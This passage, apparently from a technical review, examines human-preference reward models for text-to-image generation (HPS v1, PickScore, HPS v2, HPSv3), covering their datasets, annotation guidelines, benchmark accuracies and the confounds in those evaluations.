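The first Human Preference Score, HPS v1, also learned from unguided choices, but its comparisons were more tightly controlled. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, extracted 25,205 choices by 2,659 users from about seven weeks of chat on a Discord server. A bot there answered each prompt with up to four images, and the user sent one back for refinement. The images in a set differed only in the random seed, so the choices can't reflect a preference for one generator or setting over another. They may also differ slightly from which image users liked best, because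 a user might send back a flawed image with a promising composition, hoping the bot would fix it.

### Predicting 500 choices

Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore on 500 held-out prompts, each from a different user, with one pair of images per prompt. A scorer gets one point if its answer matches the user's, half a point if exactly one of the two answers is a tie, and zero if they pick different images. A scorer's answer is a tie when the probabilities it assigns to the two images differ by less than a threshold tuned on 500 other prompts.

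| Scorer | Score on the Pick-a-Pic test |
|---|---|
| Random baseline | 56.8% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8% |
| CLIP-H, the network PickScore starts from | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| HPS v1 | 66.7% |
| Human experts | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

The random baseline is above 50% because of the half points. Someone who always answers "tie" earns a full point on every real tie and half a point on everything else. If a share T of the examples are ties, the total is

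T + (1 − T)/2 = 0.5 + T/2

Setting this equal to 0.568 gives T = 0.136, or exactly 68 ties among 500 examples. Picking one of the two images at random would score only 50%, so the published baseline is probably the always-tie strategy.

The aesthetic predictor's identical score may also come from calling every pair a tie. Naming an image raises the expected score only if that image has a better than even chance of being the user's choice. With 13.6% ties, that requires being right on more than 0.5/0.864 = 57.9% of the pairs that have a winner. A scorer that is right on 57% of them does best by calling everything a tie, which gives it the same score as a scorer with no information. The predictor was right on 57.35% of ImageReward's pairs, so its 56.8% here is weak evidence that looks didn't matter to Pick-a-Pic's users.

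PickScore and ImageReward each score higher on their own data. ImageReward led by 2.4 points on the rankings made under its rule, and PickScore leads by 9.4 points here, although the two tests count ties differently. ImageReward barely beats CLIP-H, which had no training on preference labels. HPS v1 does much better than ImageReward, even though its 20,205 training choices amount to only about 59,000 pairs, compared with ImageReward's 136,892. Models trained on the choices of people generating images for their own purposes seem to predict other such users' choices better than models trained on trained annotators' rankings. But the models also differ in their networks and image sources, and Kirstain and colleagues leave open which difference matters most.

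*PAL* (2024), which introduces a method for learning reward models from people with different tastes, retested PickScore on a later release of Pick-a-Pic. PickScore's accuracy was 71.9% on the original test set and 68.0% on the 7,804 pairs in the later test set that it had not seen in training. It was 74.2% on the other 10,587 pairs, which overlap with the original training and validation data, so results on the whole later test set overstate its accuracy on new pairs.

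### What "superhuman" means

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman because it beats their human experts by 2.5 points at predicting which image a user chose. They explain that "superhuman" means better than a person who doesn't know the user's context, idea or motivation. The experts were friends and colleagues who saw only the prompt and the two images. Someone who types "a cat on a sofa" while planning a children's book may prefer a flat cartoon to a superb photograph, but the experts wouldn't know about the book.

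PickScore lacks that information too. Its advantage is that it was trained on more than half a million choices, which show a lot about what people using this app tend to like, while each expert relied mainly on their own taste. The lead is also small for a test of this size. Sampling error on 500 examples is up to about two points for each score, and the published margin of ±0.142 covers only the variation between three training runs.

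The Discord data gave a similar result. On 5,000 held-out choices, most of them among four images, HPS v1 picked the same image as the user 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for human participants, 32.9% for the CLIP model it was fine-tuned from and 26.1% for random guessing. A fairer human benchmark would be to have the same users judge the same images again some weeks later. Neither paper reports one, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from the users' own inconsistency.

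### What an unguided choice contains

In the earlier example, one picture shows two grey cats on a red sofa, one of them with a fifth leg, and the other is a beautiful picture of a single cat on a blue sofa. A user making a card for a friend with two cats will probably choose the first. A user who wants a desktop background may choose the second, even if both typed the same prompt. A third, who plans to retouch the picture, won't mind the fifth leg. ImageReward's annotators shared a rule for settling such conflicts, whereas each Pick-a-Pic user settles them in their own way, perhaps differently from one prompt to the next.

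The prompts often specify little. Almost any competent image generator can satisfy "female portrait photo", one prompt in the dataset, so a choice between two results depends mostly on taste and visible errors. Another prompt describes a giant ice cream cone that melts and creates a river through a city. One image may show the river and the other may not, so the choice can reveal whether the user cared about it. Only the second kind of prompt gives a reward model evidence of how much prompt alignment matters to users.

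One advantage of an unguided label is that the chooser is the person who wanted the picture, so the label can reflect intentions that a hired annotator would have to guess. But PickScore takes only the prompt and the image as input. Any intentions the user left unstated therefore act as noise in the training data, or PickScore learns an average of what other people meant by similar words.

### The look of high guidance

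Choices can also depend on a setting that users never see. Most of these generators use classifier-free guidance. At each step the generator predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + ω × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The guidance scale ω controls the exaggeration. A higher ω generally makes the image match the prompt more closely and its colours more vivid, but a very high ω produces oversaturated colours and artifacts. When both images in a Pick-a-Pic pair came from the same version of Stable Diffusion XL, users usually preferred a scale of 9 to a scale of 3. They may have liked the closer match to the prompt, the stronger colours or both. Because the two effects occur together, a reward model can learn to favour vivid colours instead of a close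 match to the prompt.

Guidance scale complicates the evidence that PickScore ranks image generators well. In one test of nine systems, Kirstain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.917 between win rates under PickScore and win rates under human rankings. The nine systems were three generators, each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9, so a scorer that had learned only to reward higher guidance could have put much of the list in the right order. A larger test used about 14,000 real user choices and 45 systems, but these were again only four generators at different guidance scales. The correlation with users' ratings was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for HPS v1, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP-H.

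*Guidance Matters* (2026) tests whether high guidance by itself raises scores. The study estimates the ordinary guidance scale equivalent to each of eight modified guidance methods, then compares each method's images with ordinary guidance at 5.5 and at the matched scale. The method's images are the same in both comparisons, so any fall in its win rate comes from the scorer rating the ordinary images higher at the matched scale. On 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts with Stable Diffusion XL, the average fall was 10.9 points under HPS v2, 11.5 under ImageReward and 1.4 under PickScore. On two other prompt sets, PickScore's average fall was between four and five points, less than half of HPS v2's.

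The study's discussion nevertheless lists PickScore among the scorers that high guidance strongly affects, while the caption to its plot of scores makes an exception for PickScore at guidance scales between 5.5 and 20. The win rates support the caption. PickScore may well have learned to give lower scores to images that look like the product of very low guidance, which this experiment doesn't cover, without its scores continuing to rise as guidance gets stronger.

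### Pleasing images and faithful ones

Kirstain and colleagues looked at validation pairs on which PickScore and CLIP-H disagreed. They noticed that PickScore often favoured the more aesthetically pleasing image, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". They don't give a count, so we can't tell how common such cases are.

The Pick-a-Pic paper also tested a loss that treats the images for other prompts in the same batch as wrong answers, as CLIP's original training does. This loss rewards a scorer for matching images to their prompts. It was expected to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test fell from 70.5% to 65.2%. The drop is further evidence that matching images to prompts is a different skill from predicting which of two candidates the user will like. However, the images for other prompts are mostly easy to rule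 out, so the experiment provides little evidence about finer checks such as counting cats.

PickScore also appears to reward alignment with the prompt. For each of 100 prompts, the authors generated 100 images and used PickScore, CLIP-H and the aesthetic predictor to select one each. PickScore's selection had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP-H's on 68.5% of prompts, and a higher CLIP-H score than the aesthetic predictor's on 90.5%. Human experts preferred PickScore's selections to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the time and to the aesthetic predictor's 85.1% of the time. PickScore therefore rewards both aesthetics and alignment to some degree, at least as these two crude scorers measure them. Judging by the authors' remark, it can still favor a better-looking image over one that matches the prompt more closely.

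Wu and colleagues similarly observed that HPS v1's scores correlate positively with CLIP's but reflect aesthetic quality more and a direct match between image and text less. They also warn that their data represent a small group of people active on one Discord server, many of them experienced at writing prompts for Stable Diffusion.

### Whose preference one score represents

PickScore gives every user the same score for the same prompt and image. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, measured what this costs by fitting separate rewards to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices. A vision-language model first labelled 50,000 images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette, composition and mood. The researchers compressed these into 50 dimensions and trained a network to score any prompt and image on each one. A user's reward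 is a weighted sum of the 50 scores:

r_u(prompt, image) = (G + b_u) · s(prompt, image)

Here s is the list of 50 scores, G is a set of weights common to all users, and b_u is one user's departure from those weights. Training fits the weights to recorded choices with the Bradley–Terry loss and penalises large departures, so the weights for a user with little data stay close to the common ones.

In a test on 50 held-out choices per user, personal weights predicted 77.1% of choices and a single set of weights shared by all users predicted 69.5%. Personal weights therefore removed about a quarter of the shared weights' errors. The gain in accuracy ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points across groups of users with shorter and longer histories. The shared weights are a stand-in for a common score, not PickScore itself, but their accuracy is similar to PickScore's accuracy on other Pick-a-Pic data.

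The gain may overstate how much users' tastes differ. Bai and colleagues don't say whether they kept all choices on one prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they didn't, a test pair could contain an image that the same user had already preferred in a training pair, because winners stay on screen. This overlap can raise accuracy more easily with personal weights than with shared ones. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) notes that Pick-a-Pic includes user identifiers but was not designed for testing predictions from a user's history.

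A second estimate is lower. In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) trained a multimodal language model to predict a user's choice from eight earlier examples. It reached 61.7% accuracy on the later release of Pick-a-Pic, compared with 57.7% for PickScore trained on the same data. Some of this gain may come from using a much larger network. A user's next choice is evidently hard to predict even from their history. On 200 of the test cases, human experts who saw the user's past choices were right 57.6% of the time, and the model was right 60.5% of the time.

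*PAL* reports a figure that seems to contradict both studies. Users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs labelled by more than one user, which is 94.4% agreement. They disagreed on none of the 2,714 such pairs in the validation and test sets. *PAL* attributes this agreement to a rubric that told labellers what to consider, but Kirstain and colleagues describe no rubric. Perfect agreement on 2,714 pairs is also hard to believe when experts scored only 68.0% on the same kind of choice. Duplicate records, or people with two accounts, would explain the agreement better than shared taste would, so these figures are a poor guide to how much users differ.

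The common score also reflects heavy users' choices more than other people's. The least active of the 631 heavy users that Bai and colleagues studied made at most 70 choices, counting both training and test pairs, so none of the other 3,744 users made more than 70. Those 3,744 users therefore supplied at most about 262,000 of the 583,747 training examples. If both papers count the same release, the 631 heavy users, 14% of the total, supplied roughly half the training data or more. PickScore's training set isn't balanced by user, unlike its test set, which has one example from each user.

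*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) finds that modelling individual users improves predictions of both personal and population-level aesthetic ratings. When Bai and colleagues used their personal rewards to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5, a language model given a profile of each user's taste chose the steered images in 63.0% of comparisons. PickScore scored them higher in only 47.6%.

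## HPS v2: aesthetics first, the prompt as tie-breaker

PickScore's users decided for themselves whether to prefer a faithful image or an attractive one. For HPS v2, Wu and colleagues gave hired annotators a written rule, as ImageReward's developers had done, but their rule gives appearance more priority over faithfulness to the prompt. They also published agreement and accuracy figures for every pair of image generators, which let readers check how much of the result comes from the rule and how much from the choice of images.

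### Images, prompts and annotators

Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2) contains 798,090 pairwise choices between images. The training part has 107,515 sets of four images, each ranked by a single annotator, and each ranking yields six pairs. The test part has 400 sets, each ranked by ten annotators. Each test set has an image from each of nine generators, and 100 also include a real photograph because their prompts are captions from MS-COCO. This gives 15,300 distinct test pairs with ten judgements each.

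The training images come from four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL-E 2 and CogView2) and from MS-COCO's photographs. The test set adds images from GLIDE, LAFITE, VQGAN+CLIP, VQ-Diffusion and FuseDream, to check whether a scorer works on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. Earlier datasets consisted mainly of images from Stable Diffusion and its variants.

About three quarters of the training prompts come from DiffusionDB, the collection ImageReward also used. Wu and colleagues found the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski in about 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts and "artstation", a portfolio website, in 28.5%. They had ChatGPT remove remarks about resolution, lighting, image quality, artists and websites, and describe the rest in one sentence. One prompt for the goddess Isis asked for a Renaissance oil painting, realism and a hyperrealist style all at once. ChatGPT rewrote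 it as a plain sentence about a regal depiction of the goddess.

After this cleaning, annotators no longer had to decide whether a picture was both a Renaissance painting and hyperrealist, so alignment should be easier to judge than in ImageReward's data. Cleaning can also delete content, as it did when it removed the actor Robert Redford from another prompt that combined him with the Star Wars character Jacen Solo. The labels are still consistent with the cleaned prompts because the generators used those prompts too, but HPS v2 learned from tidier requests than people usually write.

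The team had 50 labellers and 7 checkers. Wu and colleagues describe them as average annotators without training in art appreciation, although the paper's comparison of datasets lists them as experts. Candidates ranked 300 sets of images as a test, and 61% were hired. A candidate who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired after explaining their choices well enough. Checkers then reviewed at least 10% of the work, looking only at the image each labeller had ranked first. This catches careless work but does little to enforce a particular way of settling conflicts further down the ranking.

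### The guideline as a decision procedure

The instructions ask annotators to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and name two aspects to consider, text–image alignment and image quality. If the two conflict, the annotator should proceed as follows:

1. If one image is more attractive and better made, or the other is badly distorted or blurred, rank the better-looking image higher, even if the other fits the prompt better.
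2. If the two images are about equally appealing, read the prompt carefully and rank mainly by alignment.

Wu and colleagues illustrate quality outranking alignment with two images for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". In one, the horns have come out as elf ears. The other presumably does show horns, given the point of the example, but it has severe structural faults, repeated parts and blur. They rank the elf-eared cat higher, even though the prompt specifies little more than a cat and two horns.

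In another example, the prompt describes a ginger-haired mouse mechanic in blue overalls against neon slums. Annotators who find the two images equally appealing are told to choose the one that better shows a mouse mechanic.

For the earlier pair of images, this rule favours the attractive picture of one grey cat on a blue sofa over the picture of two grey cats, one with a fifth leg, on a red sofa. ImageReward's rule could favour the second picture because it lets a clear mismatch with the prompt outweigh a slight flaw, so its annotators had to compare the severity of the two. HPD v2's annotators considered the mismatch only if neither image looked clearly better.

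*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) also describes the guideline as putting image quality ahead of alignment. Other projects have asked raters to balance the two. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses HPS v2 as a reward, human raters gave each image a single score from 1 to 5 for both aspects together. They were supposed to give a 2 or 3 to an image that was good on one and poor on the other. They also had to avoid personal aesthetic bias, whereas HPD v2's guideline encourages personal preference.

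### Why a single score can't follow the rule exactly

Economists call an ordering lexicographic if it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. HPD v2's rule is slightly looser, because alignment decides when the images are close in quality and not only when they are exactly equal. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, trace this kind of rule to the psychologist Amos Tversky. With q for quality, a for alignment and t for the smallest quality gap that counts, it reads:

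if |q_A − q_B| > t, prefer the image with the higher q; otherwise prefer the image with the higher a

The guideline gives no value for t, so each annotator had to decide how similar "relatively similar" is.

Under a weighted sum, unlike HPD v2's rule, better alignment can make up for a large gap in quality. In the invented example used earlier, image A scores 0.9 for alignment and 0.3 for quality, and image B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, B wins by 1.3 to 1.2, but if its alignment fell to 0.3, its total would drop to 1.1 and A would win. Under HPD v2's rule with t = 0.2, B would win even with an alignment of zero, because the quality gap of 0.5 is larger than t.

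The threshold also creates a problem that no choice of weights can solve. Consider three images and the same threshold of 0.2:

| Image | Quality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.9 |

X and Y differ by only 0.15 in quality, so Y wins on alignment. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X and Z differ by 0.30, so X beats Z on quality. A reward model would have to score Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z, which is impossible with one number per image. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people consistently produce such cycles under certain experimental conditions.

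HPD v2's annotators ranked whole sets of images, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. An annotator ranking X, Y and Z therefore had to break the rule for at least one pair, and the guideline doesn't specify which. Even with careful annotators, the labels follow the written procedure only approximately.

A reward model can come close to the rule by giving quality a much larger weight than alignment. If alignment runs from 0 to 1, the score r = 5q + a is always higher for the better-looking image when the quality gap exceeds 0.2. But when the gap is 0.1, the less attractive image wins only if its alignment is more than 0.5 higher, whereas under the rule any difference in alignment would decide. A reward model that never breaks the first step will therefore give the prompt too little weight in some close pairs. Giving alignment more weight fixes some of those pairs but breaks the first step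 in others. The balance a model learns depends on how many pairs of each kind are in its training data.

### How far a prompt-blind scorer gets

The LAION aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so its accuracy on a test set is a lower bound on the share of labels that can be predicted from the images alone. Wu and colleagues ran it on their own test set and on ImageReward's. The project's official code repository, *HPS v2*, has later results for a newer test set and for the updated HPS v2.1.

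| Scorer | HPD v2 test set | Newer test set | ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, the network HPS v2 starts from | 65.1% | not reported | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 76.8% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| HPS v1 | 77.6% | 66.8% | 61.2% |
| One annotator against another | 78.1% | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 67.8% | 62.9% |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 73.2% | 65.7% |
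| HPS v2.1 | 84.1% | 74.8% | 66.8% |

The aesthetic predictor and CLIP score almost the same on ImageReward's test set. On HPD v2's test set, the predictor leads CLIP by nearly 12 points, beats the ImageReward model and comes within 1.3 points of the rate at which two annotators agree. The two test sets therefore measure different abilities. The HPD v2 results alone could suggest that preferences have little to do with prompts, but the ImageReward results do not.

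The comparison with human agreement makes the predictor look somewhat better than it should. The 78.1% figure measures agreement between two individuals, while the scorers seem to be tested against the averaged ranking of ten annotators, since HPS v2's accuracies for pairs of generators are all consistent with one judgment per prompt rather than ten. A fairer human figure is 85.0%, the rate at which one annotator matched the averaged ranking. The predictor is eight points below that.

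Researchers in language processing have long used the same kind of diagnostic. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Because the task should require both sentences, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) used ten datasets to test models that received only the hypothesis. A model that does well without the premise must be using clues that the dataset's creators left in the hypotheses.

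A strong result from part of the input doesn't show that a model trained on all of it ignores the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on hypotheses alone and another on premises and hypotheses together. On a standard dataset, the first was right 70% of the time and the second 91%. They then edited the premise in 600 examples so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. The model trained on both sentences got between 75% and 90% right for seven of the eight kinds of edit and 42% for the eighth. It had learned to use the premise even though the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the answer in its training data.

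Likewise, the aesthetic predictor's 76.8% accuracy shows that HPS v2 could have reached a high accuracy while neglecting the prompt, but not that it did. The predictor is also a rather crude way to judge images, and it was not trained on HPD v2's pairs. A network trained on those pairs without the prompts would probably score higher than 76.8%. Until someone reports the accuracy of such a network, we can't tell how much of HPS v2's 83.3% requires the prompt.

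A weak result from a model that sees only one input doesn't rule out shortcuts in a dataset either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples of shortcuts that appear only when a model sees part of both inputs. Giving a hypothesis-only model one word of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. The aesthetic predictor's 57.4% on ImageReward's test set therefore doesn't show that those labels depend on a careful reading of the prompt. The annotators may have relied on visible errors, such as malformed faces, that a predictor of general attractiveness tends to miss.

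The newer test set is the most useful check on the 76.8% figure. According to tgxs002, it was annotated similarly to the HPD v2 test set, but its images come from ten better generators, including two versions of SDXL. The aesthetic predictor falls to 57.8% on this set, almost ten points behind ImageReward. If the aesthetics-first rule alone explained the predictor's success, the predictor should have done well here too. Its high score on the original HPD v2 test set is the exception. It scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, and Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, report 59.9% on the test set they built for a later model.

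Two explanations for the drop seem plausible. Images from ten good generators may often be so close in appeal that annotators decide by the prompt or personal taste, as the guideline's second step intends. Annotators may instead still have chosen by looks, but based on differences too fine for a linear predictor to detect. Both explanations are consistent with the lower agreement between annotators, which was 65.4% instead of 78.1%.

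### Strong generators against weak ones

Every HPD v2 test pair compares images from two different sources, and some sources are much better than others. Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, usually produces a clearer, more attractive and more accurate picture than GLIDE. A scorer that recognises the better generator's picture can therefore choose correctly without checking either image against the prompt. The generator's identity is a confound because it is correlated with alignment, artifacts and aesthetics.

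HPS v2's accuracy varies greatly between pairs of generators. It picks the preferred image in 98.8% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, but in only 72.0% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Averaging the figures from Wu and colleagues over four groups of pairs shows how much the overall result owes to easy comparisons:

| Images compared | Share of test pairs | Annotators agree | HPS v2 is right |
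|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the four training generators | 16% | 65% | 75% |
| A training generator and a test-only generator | 52% | 85% | 89% |
| Two of the five test-only generators | 26% | 72% | 75% |
| A real photograph and any generator | 6% | 78% | 88% |

Over half of the test pairs compare one of the four training generators with one of the five test-only generators, most of which are much weaker. HPS v2 is most accurate on these pairs. On pairs from the four training generators alone, its accuracy is about 75%, and people agree only 65% of the time, almost the same rate as in ImageReward's data and on the newer test set. HPD v2's higher overall agreement therefore seems to come from easier pairs rather than from clearer instructions or better annotators.

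This matters for the training labels too, because the training images come only from the four closer generators and from photographs. A typical training label is one person's choice between images, and a second person would often choose differently. If those images were often similar in appeal, annotators also had more chances to use the prompt as a tie-breaker than the test set's lopsided pairs suggest. Neither the priority in the guideline nor the predictor's 76.8% shows how much alignment counted in those 645,090 choices.

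A simple calculation shows how accurate a scorer could be by recognizing generators alone. Suppose the training generator wins 90% of its comparisons with the test-only generators, and the scorer always picks it in those comparisons and guesses on the rest. It would be right on 90% of the 52% of the test set made up of those comparisons and on half of the remaining 48%, for a total of about 71%, six points above CLIP. The 90% is an assumption, since the paper reports how often people agreed on each pair of generators but not how often each generator won.

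*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect directly for video. It predicted each human choice using only the names of the two generators, picking whichever had won more often against the other in the rest of the data. This method correctly predicted between 74.1% and 78.2% of the labels on three benchmarks, and on each it beat VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences between videos. PickScore, applied to video frames, was the best of 11 models at telling a strong generator's output from a weaker one's, with an average of 81.3%. Predicting the choices in HPD v2 from generator names would show how much of the 83.3% those names can explain.

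HPS v2 can't have relied only on memorised generator identities. It was not trained on images from the five test-only generators, yet it was right in 89% of their comparisons with familiar ones. It must have used more general signs of quality, or of resemblance to the familiar generators. Image size may have been one such sign. GLIDE, LAFITE and VQ-Diffusion produced images 256 pixels wide, while both versions of Stable Diffusion produced images 512 pixels wide. Softness from the lower resolution could reveal the weaker generator to both people and scorers, and annotators had instructions to penalise blur.

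VQGAN+CLIP is an exception. When its images were compared with FuseDream's or VQ-Diffusion's, HPS v2 was right only 51.5% of the time, although annotators agreed with each other on 61.6% and 65.3% of these pairs. VQGAN+CLIP makes an image by repeatedly adjusting it to increase its CLIP score for matching the prompt. HPS v2 was fine-tuned from CLIP, so it may overrate such images. This can't be the whole explanation, because FuseDream also optimises its images with CLIP, and HPS v2 is fairly accurate when comparing them with Stable Diffusion's.

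Rankings of generators are also more consistent where the gaps are wide. The benchmark in the project's repository ranks 22 generators by their average scores from HPS v2 and HPS v2.1. The two versions give the same order from eighth place down, and both clearly separate GLIDE from Stable Diffusion. But all seven generators at the top change places, with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 dropping from first to fifth, so the two versions give different predictions of which of the best generators people would prefer.

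The benchmark also contains a hint that HPS v2 measures more than general attractiveness. Wu and colleagues note that CogView2 produces images of high aesthetic quality but is harder to control through the prompt, and both versions of HPS rank it only 15th. The low rank could reflect poor alignment with the prompt or flaws that the aesthetic predictor doesn't detect, so this evidence is at most suggestive.

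### What the freezing experiments show

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP into HPS v2 by training only the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24. They then repeated the training with different numbers of layers frozen.

| Layers that training could change | Accuracy on the HPD v2 test set |
|---|---|
| None (CLIP as released) | 65.1% |
| 11 text layers only | 78.37% |
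| 20 image layers only | 82.89% |
| 20 image layers and 11 text layers | 83.27% |

Freezing the whole text encoder lowers accuracy by only 0.38 points, while freezing the whole image encoder lowers it by 4.9. Training five image layers recovers most of the second loss, bringing accuracy back to 82.30%. Training 16 text layers instead of 11 gives slightly higher accuracy, 83.29%. The small differences are weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues chose the model's settings by their accuracy on the same test set.

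The results suggest that learning HPD v2's preferences mainly requires changing how CLIP encodes images, and that its existing encoding of the prompts is nearly sufficient. That is plausible because ChatGPT had rewritten most of the prompts as plain sentences, much like the captions in CLIP's training data. It also fits the aesthetics-first guideline, since an encoder that gets better at detecting blur, distortion and pleasing composition can follow the first step without any change to how it encodes text.

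A frozen text encoder still produces different vectors for "a cat with two horns" and "a cat with elf ears", so the image encoder can learn to place images of horned cats closer to the first. The image encoder can also learn to move every attractive image closer to the average text vector, which raises that image's score for almost any prompt. Both changes would improve accuracy with the text encoder frozen, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

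The version with a frozen image encoder is just as ambiguous. It might seem that a model whose text encoder alone improved must have become better at using prompts. Suppose, however, that training merely adds the same vector v to every prompt's text vector. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors to a standard length, the score becomes

s(image, prompt) = E_text(prompt) · E_image(image) + v · E_image(image)

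The added term ignores the prompt and has the same form as LAION's aesthetic predictor, which reaches 76.8% on this test set by itself. Much of the rise from 65.1% to 78.37% could therefore come from the text encoder learning which images people tend to prefer, regardless of the prompt.

A more direct test would follow Srikanth and Rudinger and change the prompt while keeping the images fixed. Take two equally well-made pictures, H with a horned cat and E with an elf-eared cat, and score both under each prompt:

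[s(H, "horns") − s(E, "horns")] − [s(H, "elf ears") − s(E, "elf ears")]

Any part of the score that depends only on the image cancels, including a general preference for one of the two pictures. A result near zero would mean the prompt made no difference to the comparison, while a clearly positive one would mean the scorer had responded to the horns or the ears.

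## What changes when the annotators' instructions and labels change

HPSv3, the 2025 successor to HPS v2, has a larger network, a wider range of images, more annotators per pair and a new instruction. HPS v2's instruction told annotators to put appearance first and use the prompt mainly to settle close calls, while HPSv3's sets no order of priority. Because so much else changed at the same time, comparing the two scorers doesn't show how much the instruction matters. Projects that collected a separate label for each criterion show more clearly how people combine the criteria.

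### HPSv3's network and images

Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (VLM), meaning a large language model that also takes images as input. The VLM processes the prompt and image together, whereas CLIP encodes them separately. The VLM's input images are also larger, about 448 pixels wide instead of 224, so small parts such as hands are about twice as many pixels wide.

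The training loss allows for doubtful labels. For each image the network outputs a mean score and a spread, and the predicted probability that the first image is preferred is the average of σ(r₁ − r₂) over scores drawn from the two distributions. If the first image's mean is 3 points higher and both spreads are near zero, the probability is 0.95. With a spread of 2 for each image, it falls to about 0.8, which reduces the penalty if the label is wrong.

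The dataset, HPDv3, contains 1.08 million images and 1.17 million pairs. The images include real photographs and the output of 16 generators, ranging from the old and weak GLIDE to newer systems such as FLUX.1-dev. Ma and colleagues took the top 10% of photographs in each category by aesthetic score, nearly 58,000 in all. A VLM described each photograph, and generators made competing images from the description. The photograph was therefore chosen for its high aesthetic score and should also match the text, which was written to describe it. If it beats the generated image on both aesthetics and match to the text, the pair gives a reward model no evidence about which of the two qualities should weigh more.

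HPDv3 also includes about 332,000 images from the commercial generator Midjourney, with the choices its users made on Discord. Those users received no annotation instructions.

### The instruction

Before labelling the other pairs, annotators had to give the expected answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, taken from a set that professional artists had labelled. Artists may weigh composition and finish more than other people do, so the test may have selected annotators who do the same.

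In the guideline in their supplement, Ma and colleagues ask annotators to consider detail, "chipping", text, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions, and then choose the image they prefer. They add the tip "do not only consider the text and image correlation", but no matching tip against considering only looks. Elsewhere in the supplement, however, they list three key dimensions, with prompt alignment first, followed by aesthetic quality and overall coherence. Annotators who worked from the tip could reasonably have given the prompt less weight than annotators who worked from the list.

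Neither version of HPSv3's instructions tells annotators what to do when the criteria conflict, so they had to combine the criteria as they saw fit. ImageReward and HPS v2 each gave annotators a rule for choosing between a picture that matches the prompt but shows five-legged cats and a prettier one that doesn't match.

Two sample records in the supplement describe annotators as correctly or incorrectly identifying an image as synthetic, which is a different task from choosing the better image for a prompt. The wording may be left over from another project, but if it is accurate, some labels measure realism. Annotators took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds to answer in these two records, which is enough time to form an overall impression but leaves little time to check a long description.

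### What the agreement filter removes

Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. Ma and colleagues trained only on annotated pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95. They also mention a 90% agreement threshold. Confidence can't simply be the share of votes, because one sample record has a confidence of 0.98 with 8 out of 9 votes.

A filter like this removes pairs on which people disagree, and conflicts between criteria are an obvious source of disagreement. Suppose nine people vote independently and a pair survives if at least eight of them agree:

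| Share of all people who would choose image A | Chance that the pair survives |
|---|---|
| 95% | 93% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 60% | 7% |

Suppose a fifth of all pairs are conflicts that split people 60 to 40, and people choose the same image 95% of the time on the rest. After filtering, conflicts make up only 2% of the pairs. These proportions are invented, but a strict agreement filter will have a similar effect whenever conflicts divide people.

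Some conflicts between prompt match and image quality would survive the filter, because nearly everyone will reject an image that matches the prompt if its subject has melted into the background. A reward model trained on the filtered pairs can therefore learn that gross deformity outweighs a missing detail, but it gets little evidence about whether a smaller flaw, such as a fifth leg, does too. Giving annotators a firm rule for trading off the two would preserve more of the close conflicts, because annotators who follow the same rule agree more often. HPDv3 combined a strict filter with an instruction that didn't say how to resolve conflicts, and that combination probably loses the most of them.

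Someone could find out how many it lost by rating alignment and quality separately on a sample of kept and rejected pairs. The existing evidence is indirect. On HPDv3's test set, CLIP's similarity score picks the preferred image only 48.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. CLIP is a crude measure of alignment, so this doesn't show that annotators ignored the prompt. But looks predict their choices better, since the LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, is right 59.9% of the time. Its ranking of 11 image generators has a correlation of 0.76 with the human ranking, compared with 0.30 for CLIP, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.94 for HPSv3.

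Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" between annotators of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for the HPS v2 dataset, and present the difference as a sign of reliability. The 59.9% figure is far below the 78.1% agreement that HPS v2's developers measured on their test set, so the two teams must have measured different things or different pairs.

### Swapping the training data

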